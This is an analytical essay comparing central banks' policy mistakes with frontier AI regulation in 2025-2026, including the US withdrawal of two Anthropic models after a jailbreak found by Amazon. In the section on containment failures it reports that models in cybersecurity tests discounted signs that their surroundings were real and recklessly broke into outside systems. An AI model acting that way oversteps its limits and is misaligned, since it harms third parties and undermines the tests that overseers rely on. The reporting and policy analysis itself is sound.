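Even if the staff memo was right about how many banks could meet the requirement, nobody could tell from that number what the requirement would do on top of the Treasury's policy, which was only weeks old. In the baseline example, one agency should remove 10 units of risk by choosing a strictness of 5. If two agencies each do so without allowing for the other, they remove 20 units, which is 10 too many, even though both calculations look correct on paper. AI companies could face the same problem as several agencies, states and countries write rules for the same models.

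The Federal Reserve waited until April 1938, eleven months after the recession began, to lower reserve requirements, and it only partly reversed the increases. The Treasury released its sterilised gold the same month, and the economy began to recover that summer. The timing fits a monetary explanation, but the two changes came too close together to tell from the timing which one mattered.

### The European Central Bank in 2008 and 2011

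In June 2008 inflation in the euro area reached 4%, about twice what the ECB aimed for, mainly because of oil and food prices. The bank raised its main rate by a quarter point on 3 July to prevent *second-round effects*, in which workers respond to expensive energy by demanding higher wages and companies respond by raising other prices. When a reporter at the press conference asked why the bank was so sure that growth would hold up, its president, Jean-Claude Trichet, replied that "there is only one needle in our compass", meaning price stability (Trichet and Papademos, 2008, *Introductory statement with Q&A*).

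The ECB was also reassured because loans to companies were still growing by 14.2% a year, which suggested that the turmoil in financial markets had not yet cut off credit. But lending can be slow to reflect a crisis, because worried companies may draw on credit lines that banks agreed to in better times. In August the ECB said new information had strengthened the case for its rate increase. Later figures showed that the economy had already begun to shrink. Lehman Brothers, a large American investment bank, collapsed in September, and by October the ECB was cutting rates.

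In April 2011, with energy prices rising again and inflation at 2.6%, the ECB raised its rate from 1% to 1.25%, hours after Portugal announced it was asking for European help with its debts (European Sources Online, *ECB raises rates for first time since 2008*, 2011). Reporters asked whether this would deepen the trouble in Portugal, Greece and Ireland. Trichet answered that the bank was responsible for price stability for 331 million people, and that stable inflation expectations would keep long-term interest rates lower for all of them (Trichet and Constâncio, *Introductory statement to the press conference (with Q&A)*, 2011). The decision was unanimous, as the one in 2008 had been. The ECB raised the rate again in July, to 1.5%.

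The Irish Times (2022) calls the ECB's 2008 interest rate increase a "knee-jerk reaction". It argues that the 2011 increases strained weaker economies so much that investors lost confidence in the ECB's ability to hold the euro together.

The direct damage was probably small. *Why Leaning Against the Wind Is the Wrong Monetary Policy for Sweden* (Svensson, 2014) uses a Riksbank estimate that an interest rate 1 percentage point higher for a year adds about half a point to unemployment over the next few years. The ECB reversed its 2011 increases by December, so their combined effect was like that of a rate about a quarter point higher for one year. If the Swedish estimate held for the euro area, they would have added roughly 0.1 points to unemployment, and the 2008 increase even less. Euro area unemployment actually rose by about 2 points between 2011 and 2013.

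This estimate compares raising rates with leaving them unchanged. The harm was greater if the ECB should have been cutting rates, and much greater if The Irish Times is right about investors' confidence. But governments were also cutting their budgets and many banks were weak, so it is hard to say how much of investors' fear the half-point rise caused.

### Sweden and household debt

Sweden's economy rebounded quickly from the financial crisis, and in July 2010 the Riksbank began the first of seven interest rate increases. Riksbank's *Repo rate raised to 0.5 per cent* (2010) gives the recovery as the main reason and adds that household debt had increased significantly. Deputy governors Lars Svensson and Karolina Ekholm objected. Ekholm was worried about government debts in the euro area.

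Svensson thought the majority had confused growth with recovery. In *Two serious mistakes in the Goodfriend and King review*, he points out that output was growing but was still 5% below its peak, and that unemployment was about 9% when the Riksbank considered 6.5% sustainable. The Riksbank itself forecast that inflation would fall below its 2% target. *Practical Monetary Policy* (Svensson, 2011) shows that the Federal Reserve had similar forecasts that summer but did the opposite, keeping its rate near zero and preparing to buy more bonds.

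Per Jansson, who later became a deputy governor, defended the increases as a response to "normal things that central banks look at". In the interview, quoted in The Money Illusion's *Hawks try to rewrite history*, he cited growth of about 6%, inflation of about 2% and household credit growth of about 9%. In an outside review commissioned by the Swedish parliament, *Review of the Riksbank's Monetary Policy 2010-2015*, Goodfriend and King (2015) found the increases "not unreasonable" given what the bank knew. They warned against judging with hindsight and noted that the dissenters had never voted for a rate more than a quarter point below the majority's. They were more critical of the following years, when the bank was slow to cut.

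Svensson answers that his votes were first steps towards a much lower rate. He also has a good reply to the charge of hindsight, since the unemployment figures and the low inflation forecast were available in June 2010. Officials who still wanted higher rates needed another reason, and household debt was the obvious one.

Svensson weighed that reason with the Riksbank's own estimates. A rate 1 point higher for a year would leave household debt, after inflation, 0.25% lower in five years. Research on past crises suggests that this would cut the probability of a crisis by 0.02 percentage points. If a crisis adds 5 points to unemployment, the expected benefit is

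0.0002 × 5 = 0.001 points of unemployment

Lower debt might also make a crisis slightly milder, which brings the total benefit to about 0.002 points. The harm is half a point, roughly 250 times as large. The inputs are uncertain, but they would have to be very wrong to reverse the result.

The tightening may even have made the debt problem worse. The Riksbank watched the ratio of debt to income. Higher rates slow the growth of both, but debt reacts more slowly because Swedes renewed only about a seventh of their mortgages each year. If debt is 170 and income is 100, and higher rates lower debt by 1% and income by 2%, the ratio rises from 170% to almost 172%. Svensson found a similar rise in a simulation. The Riksbank estimated that higher rates would lower the ratio slightly, but it couldn't rule out an increase.

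Svensson estimates that unemployment rose about 1.2 percentage points higher than it would have if the repo rate had stayed at 0.25%. He was a participant in the dispute, and his estimate relies on the Riksbank's main model. Goodfriend and King criticised both sides for trusting such models too much. Still, the bank's later decisions are consistent with his estimate. It had cut the rate back to 0.25% by July 2014 and to −0.35% a year later, according to the Riksbank's *Repo rate cut to −0.35 per cent* (2015).

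### How these errors differ from doing too little

A regulator who believes there are 10 units of unwanted risk when there are none will set a strictness of 5 and overshoot by 10. With squared losses, the loss is 100 a year, the same as from doing nothing about 10 units of real risk, so the total depends on how long each error lasts. If the regulator repeals the mistaken rule after a year, the total loss is 100, while three years of mistaken inaction lead to a loss of 300.

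Central banks can usually undo a rate increase quickly. Critics know who raised the rate and when, so they can call for a reversal, and the committee can make one at its next meeting. The ECB did so within months in both cases, the second time under a new president, Mario Draghi. When officials fail to act, there is no specific decision for critics to challenge, and in 1930 more banks closed while officials waited. But the Riksbank took three years to return its rate to where it had started, because its board was slower to change course than the ECB, even though its increases were just as easy to reverse.

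Reversing a decision doesn't always reverse its effects. A bank that failed in October 1931 didn't reopen when rates fell in February. In the example, if half the projects that the mistaken rule stopped never restart, society remains 5 units from its target after the repeal. That adds a loss of 25 a year, so the total loss over three years is 150 instead of 100.

The central banks also differed in how well they understood their tools. In 1931 the Federal Reserve knew how higher rates would protect gold and accepted the harm to the economy. In 1936 it may have mistaken reserves that banks were holding as a cushion for idle money, and in 2010 the Riksbank may have raised the household debt ratio it was trying to lower. Acting more aggressively doesn't help when a tool may be having the opposite of its intended effect.

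### The mistakes that nobody remembers

Counting these episodes is a poor way to find out whether central banks more often do too much or too little. Economists study them because a crisis followed. Suppose central banks raise rates as a precaution 200 times, and a recession follows one increase in ten purely by chance. Historians will find 20 apparent blunders and write little about the other 180. If some of those 180 prevented inflation, the record won't show it, because the inflation never happened.

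The same bias affects cases where central banks did too little. If a central bank ignores a rise in oil prices that then fades, it has made a good decision, but few people will write about it. Romer and Romer's approach of collecting past decisions to tighten, regardless of the outcome, is a better guide than a list of disasters.

Central banks can also overcorrect for past mistakes. The Martens Centre's *Atoning for Past Mistakes is not a Monetary Policy Strategy* argues that the ECB was so determined not to repeat its 2011 rate increases that it was too patient when prices rose in 2021. ECB president Christine Lagarde said in July 2021 that the bank had "learned from history".

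Forceful action has succeeded too. In July 2012 investors feared that Spain and Italy would leave the euro, and Spain was paying more than 7% to borrow for ten years. The fear reinforced itself, as in a bank run. A country that owes 120% of its annual income eventually pays an extra 1.2% of that income for each percentage point added to its interest rate, which makes default more likely and lenders more nervous. ECB president Mario Draghi said that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and in September the bank announced that it could buy unlimited amounts of a troubled country's bonds if the country accepted conditions. By the end of the year, Spain's rate had fallen to little above 5%, although the bank had bought no bonds under the programme.

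Most economists consider the ECB's pledge a success, although the head of Germany's central bank opposed the programme and the recession lasted into 2013. A pledge with a fixed budget might have failed completely, since investors could have kept selling until the money ran out. But a central bank also needs the means to carry out its promise. In September 1992 the Bank of England tried to defend the pound by raising its rate from 10% to 12% and announcing a further rise to 15%, all in one day, and gave up that evening. It was running out of foreign currency, whereas the ECB could create as many euros as it had promised to spend.

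## What have governments done about frontier AI, and how well are the effects known?

Most government measures on frontier AI in 2025 and 2026 required companies to test their models and report on them. The main exception came from the United States, whose president had promised that government would not hinder the industry.

A measure is restrained or forceful only relative to what a fully informed regulator would have done, which nobody knows. The table therefore sorts the main measures as of early December 2026 by what they require, when they start and how quickly they take full effect.

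| Measure | Strength | Speed | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Documentation, plus testing and incident reports for the most capable models | A year without fines, then full enforcement | Since August 2025 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Detailed requirements before sale | Two stages | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans and incident reports | At once | Since January 2026 |
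| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with faster incident reports | At once | From January 2027 |
| China's planned AI legislation | Not yet known | Not yet known | In preparation |
| US framework for frontier models | Voluntary on paper, with government access up to 30 days before release | Unclear, because the text is secret | Reportedly complete since August 2026 |
| US export controls on two Anthropic models | Withdrawal from all users | Within hours | June 2026, three days after release |

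### Reporting duties and postponed rules

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Enforcement was due to begin in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2025.

The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to start in August 2026 too. In May the EU postponed them by sixteen months, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. One reason was that companies lacked technical standards they could follow to show compliance. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard didn't come out until October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the demands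 on high-risk systems excessive and the changes mostly cosmetic, and concludes that the EU had only given itself more time.

Without standards, companies would have had to guess what the law required, so officials had good reason to doubt how much risk the rules would remove. But that doubt could equally have supported milder rules that started on time. The EU moved faster where it saw a clear harm. In the same reform, it banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and the European Commission's *AI Act* dates the ban from December 2026.

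California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, which requires incident reports within 72 hours. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, about a millionth of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May 2026 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The fine alone would hardly deter a large company, though the publicity might.

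Since 2023, China has required many public chatbots to undergo a security assessment before launch. In November 2026, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that called for a voluntary framework for companies to show the government their most advanced models before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Just Security points out that the president couldn't lawfully have created one without authority from a new or existing statute, and ten days later the administration relied on an existing statute.

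### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in software. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

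Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. When given certain prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials on 11 June, according to media reports compiled in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

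The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. The order covered people abroad, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the order by letter at 5:21 p.m. A source told Nolan that officials gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

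Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks said that officials first asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order after he refused.

Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but other researchers can check its claims about what public models can do. The government's letter gave no technical details to check. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the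 restrictions.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

### What did the withdrawal achieve?

Anthropic added a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often, mostly from programmers doing routine work. How much it reduced the risk depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Suppose all the models that can find software flaws create 10 units of risk, and the jailbreak accounts for half a unit. Even withdrawing the model completely would then remove only half a unit, because attackers can use the other models. If the jailbreak was a first step towards Mythos 5's full abilities, its share could have been much larger. Semafor reported that officials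 suspected a group linked to China had already used it, but it was unclear what evidence they had.

The withdrawal probably did little direct damage. Forrester's *Total Recall* notes that it came so soon after the launch that most companies hadn't yet built the models into their products. A later suspension could do far more damage, since businesses and hospitals might depend on the model by then.

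The American order's effect on foreign competitors is less clear. Shares in the Chinese developer z.ai rose by more than 30% the following Monday, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). But z.ai had also just released a new model, so the rise doesn't measure the order's effect. Chinese models were already more popular than American ones on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many models. Politicians in France and Britain responded to the order by calling for AI that no foreign government could switch off, but those calls could take years to have any effect.

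The order may have had its largest effect on models it didn't cover. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the company had permission for a broad launch. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to have its staff work alongside government testers. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that companies now know the department has tools "to limit the dissemination of the models", according to S&P Global (2026).

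Fear of another order could therefore make companies more cooperative. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, expects it to make them less open with the government about what their models can do. Amazon's warning led to a competitor's model becoming unavailable within two days, so a company that found a similar flaw in its own model might now hesitate to report it. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either.

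### A licence without published rules

Critics with different political views say that the United States now licenses frontier models without admitting it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licence, though no single step does. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much closer to the administration's views on technology, reaches the same conclusion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports the complaint that this is "the worst version" of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after the fact.

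The legal basis is also doubtful. Export law treats handing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But Fable 5's users receive only its answers, not its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access alone doesn't count as an export. The department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. A company that had lost access sued on 23 June.

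Kessler said that the government based the order on its own assessment of the risk and that the law didn't require a review by other departments. This position has some merit, because a review by four departments might have taken weeks, and a dangerous model could cause harm in that time. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law.

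The order was quick and easy to reverse, which helps when a regulator is unsure of the danger. Its weakness was that the government had published no test for when to use it. An official told Axios that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release, but companies can't tell from this how officials measure capability or what result would satisfy them. Without a test, it is also harder for the government to answer suspicion about its motives. The Defense Department had already put Anthropic on a security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

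Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. An if-then rule could use these scores as its condition, so that companies would know in advance what leads to a withdrawal. But the companies that face withdrawal shouldn't make the final decision on the scores.

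The voluntary framework doesn't fill the gap. Officials reportedly completed it in early August and kept it secret. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, was still asking in October which models it covers (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The administration was still withholding it in November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* warns that if the framework relies on a threshold of computing power, companies could get around it. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a delayed release is due to a rule, a private request or the company's own caution, so they can't learn what the framework does. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied with the request about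 GPT-5.6 but said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

### The containment failures

In the weeks after the models' return, between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

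All of this happened during the tests that regulators rely on, so a licence required before release would have come too late. A rule requiring more testing could even have increased the danger, unless it also set standards for isolating the test systems. Suppose each unit of strictness in a testing rule removes 2 units of risk from released models but adds half a unit from accidents during tests. Each unit of strictness then reduces total risk by only 1.5 units. A regulator that overlooked the accidents and chose a strictness of 5 would leave 2.5 units of unwanted risk.

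Reporting laws may not cover such incidents either. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but probably not a break-in that injures nobody and involves no deception. At a panel with the think tank CSIS, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argued that voluntary reports had proved insufficient and called for mandatory reporting, powers to investigate and more insight into how companies use their models internally.

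The response in Washington was mostly proposals. Members of Congress had introduced bills called the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress describes as early attempts to deal with some of these issues. In November Amodei was still setting out what a federal law should contain, along with his plan to pace development. In June the government had withdrawn a model within two days because of a jailbreak that may have been harmless, but it had no comparable tool ready when models broke into other people's systems.

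### How much do technology rules change?

No study has yet measured how much risk any of these AI rules removes (*k* in the running example). Economists have measured the effects of other technology rules, and their results suggest how uncertain a regulator should be.

In the late 1980s, jaw implants from Vitek, a small American company, began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied the plastic. DuPont and other suppliers then withdrew from the market for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices before and after the withdrawal. Implant patenting fell by about 35% relative to the other devices, even though the new legal risk was mainly to the suppliers. If courts held chipmakers or cloud providers liable for harm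 done by AI, developers could lose their suppliers in the same way.

Reducing liability can also reduce innovation. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that medical device patenting fell in US states that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits have less reason to buy equipment that prevents mistakes. An increase in liability reduced innovation in one case and a decrease reduced it in the other, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on who is liable and whether a new product can reduce the danger. Neither study measured how many injuries liability prevented, so they are better evidence of a rule's effect on innovation than of *k*.

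The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and gives people more control over their personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the apps and halved the number of new ones in the following quarters. Because the law affected apps throughout the store at the same time, they had no clearly unaffected group for comparison, and other changes in the app market are hard to rule out as causes.

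*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares investment in young European and American technology companies. In the first months after GDPR took effect, the number of weekly deals for the European companies fell by 17.6% relative to the American ones, and the average amount per deal fell by 39.6%. These figures cover only the short run, and some investors may just have been waiting to see how officials would apply the law.

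Other studies come closer to measuring whether the GDPR achieved its aims. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies they use for services such as advertising and visitor tracking. A week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, where regulators were paying most attention. *The Economic Consequences of Data Privacy Regulation* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2020) found that a company tracking consumers on travel websites could see 12.5% fewer of them, but could follow the rest for longer.

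A regulator that measured the effect after a week would have badly misjudged the effect after seven months. If a rule at first removes 2 units of risk per unit of strictness, and this falls steadily to zero over a year, its average effect is 1 unit. A rule of strictness 5 would then remove all 10 units of unwanted risk on the first day but leave an average of 5 over the year. The advertising result suggests that enforcement can keep a rule's effect from fading, and therefore that an AI agency's budget matters as much as the wording of the law.

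### Chip controls and the direction of their effect

American controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022, are the closest precedent for a limit on computing power. Their cost to American companies is fairly well documented. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied US export controls on Chinese companies more broadly, comparing the affected American suppliers with similar companies. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in total stock market value, as well as revenue and jobs.

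The benefit of the export controls is much less certain. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling is done in secret. Depending on the true number, smuggled chips could have been anywhere from a very small to a substantial part of China's supply.

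Experts also disagree about whether the controls hold China back in the long run. Neil Shah, an analyst whom Gordon quotes, says that the controls have kept Chinese companies from the cutting edge, but that these companies now have their own chips and software. That second effect makes later controls weaker. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese model with public weights was about three months behind the best public closed models in December 2026. Because nobody can observe how far behind China would be without the controls, supporters can argue that the gap would otherwise have closed, and opponents can argue that four years of controls have achieved only a three-month gap.

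If even the sign of *k* is in doubt, the attenuation principle favours a weak rule. But most of these studies measure burden, and doubt about a rule's burden is different from doubt about its effect on risk. A regulator may know that a test will stop dangerous releases without knowing how many start-ups the test will discourage.

### How AI oversight differs from setting interest rates

Central banks are also unsure of their *k*. Coibion (2012), in *Are the Effects of Monetary Policy Shocks Big or Small?*, compared two standard methods of estimating what happens when the Federal Reserve unexpectedly raises its rate by 1 percentage point. Industrial production fell by less than 1% under one method and by more than 4% under the other. Even after decades of research, the estimates differed by a factor of about six. But both showed a fall, whereas AI regulators often can't be sure of even the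 direction of a policy's effect.

A central bank also knows its target. The Federal Reserve aims for 2% inflation, and anyone can check how far it has missed. No government has set a comparable figure for risk from AI. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for providers of the most capable models, the companies themselves define which risks are acceptable. Two officials could therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about the unwanted risk, *x*.

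Price and employment figures arrive every month, while evidence on AI comes from irregular tests and disclosures, so regulators learn more slowly. Suppose that each policy decision gives an independent estimate of *k* with a standard deviation of 4, and the regulator wants to reduce that to 0.5. Averaging *n* estimates divides the standard deviation by the square root of *n*, so the regulator needs 64 decisions. The Federal Reserve, with eight scheduled meetings a year, would need eight years. A government that passes one major AI law every two years would need 128 years. Eight years is too low for the Federal Reserve, because its decisions are far from independent experiments, but AI would also have changed beyond recognition long before 128 years had passed.

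A central bank can undo a rate increase at its next meeting, but reversing AI policy is more complicated. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the law will take full effect only in 2028. When it became clear that the standards would be late, lawmakers needed a new regulation to change the dates, and they adopted it about two months before the original deadline. The American export controls, by contrast, lasted less than three weeks. So governments can act and reverse quickly on AI, but in 2026 they did so with a tool that had no published rules, while the AI Act, which has published rules, was slow. Central banks combine speed with published rules, because lawmakers give them a goal in advance and leave each decision to a committee that explains its reasons and publishes its votes.

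An AI regulator does have one advantage over a central bank, because only a few companies develop frontier models. A government can require them to disclose their plans, send its own experts to test a model before release, and apply a rule to one model without affecting the rest of the economy. Interest rates work through the choices of millions of households and businesses, and a central bank can't ask each of them what they will do.
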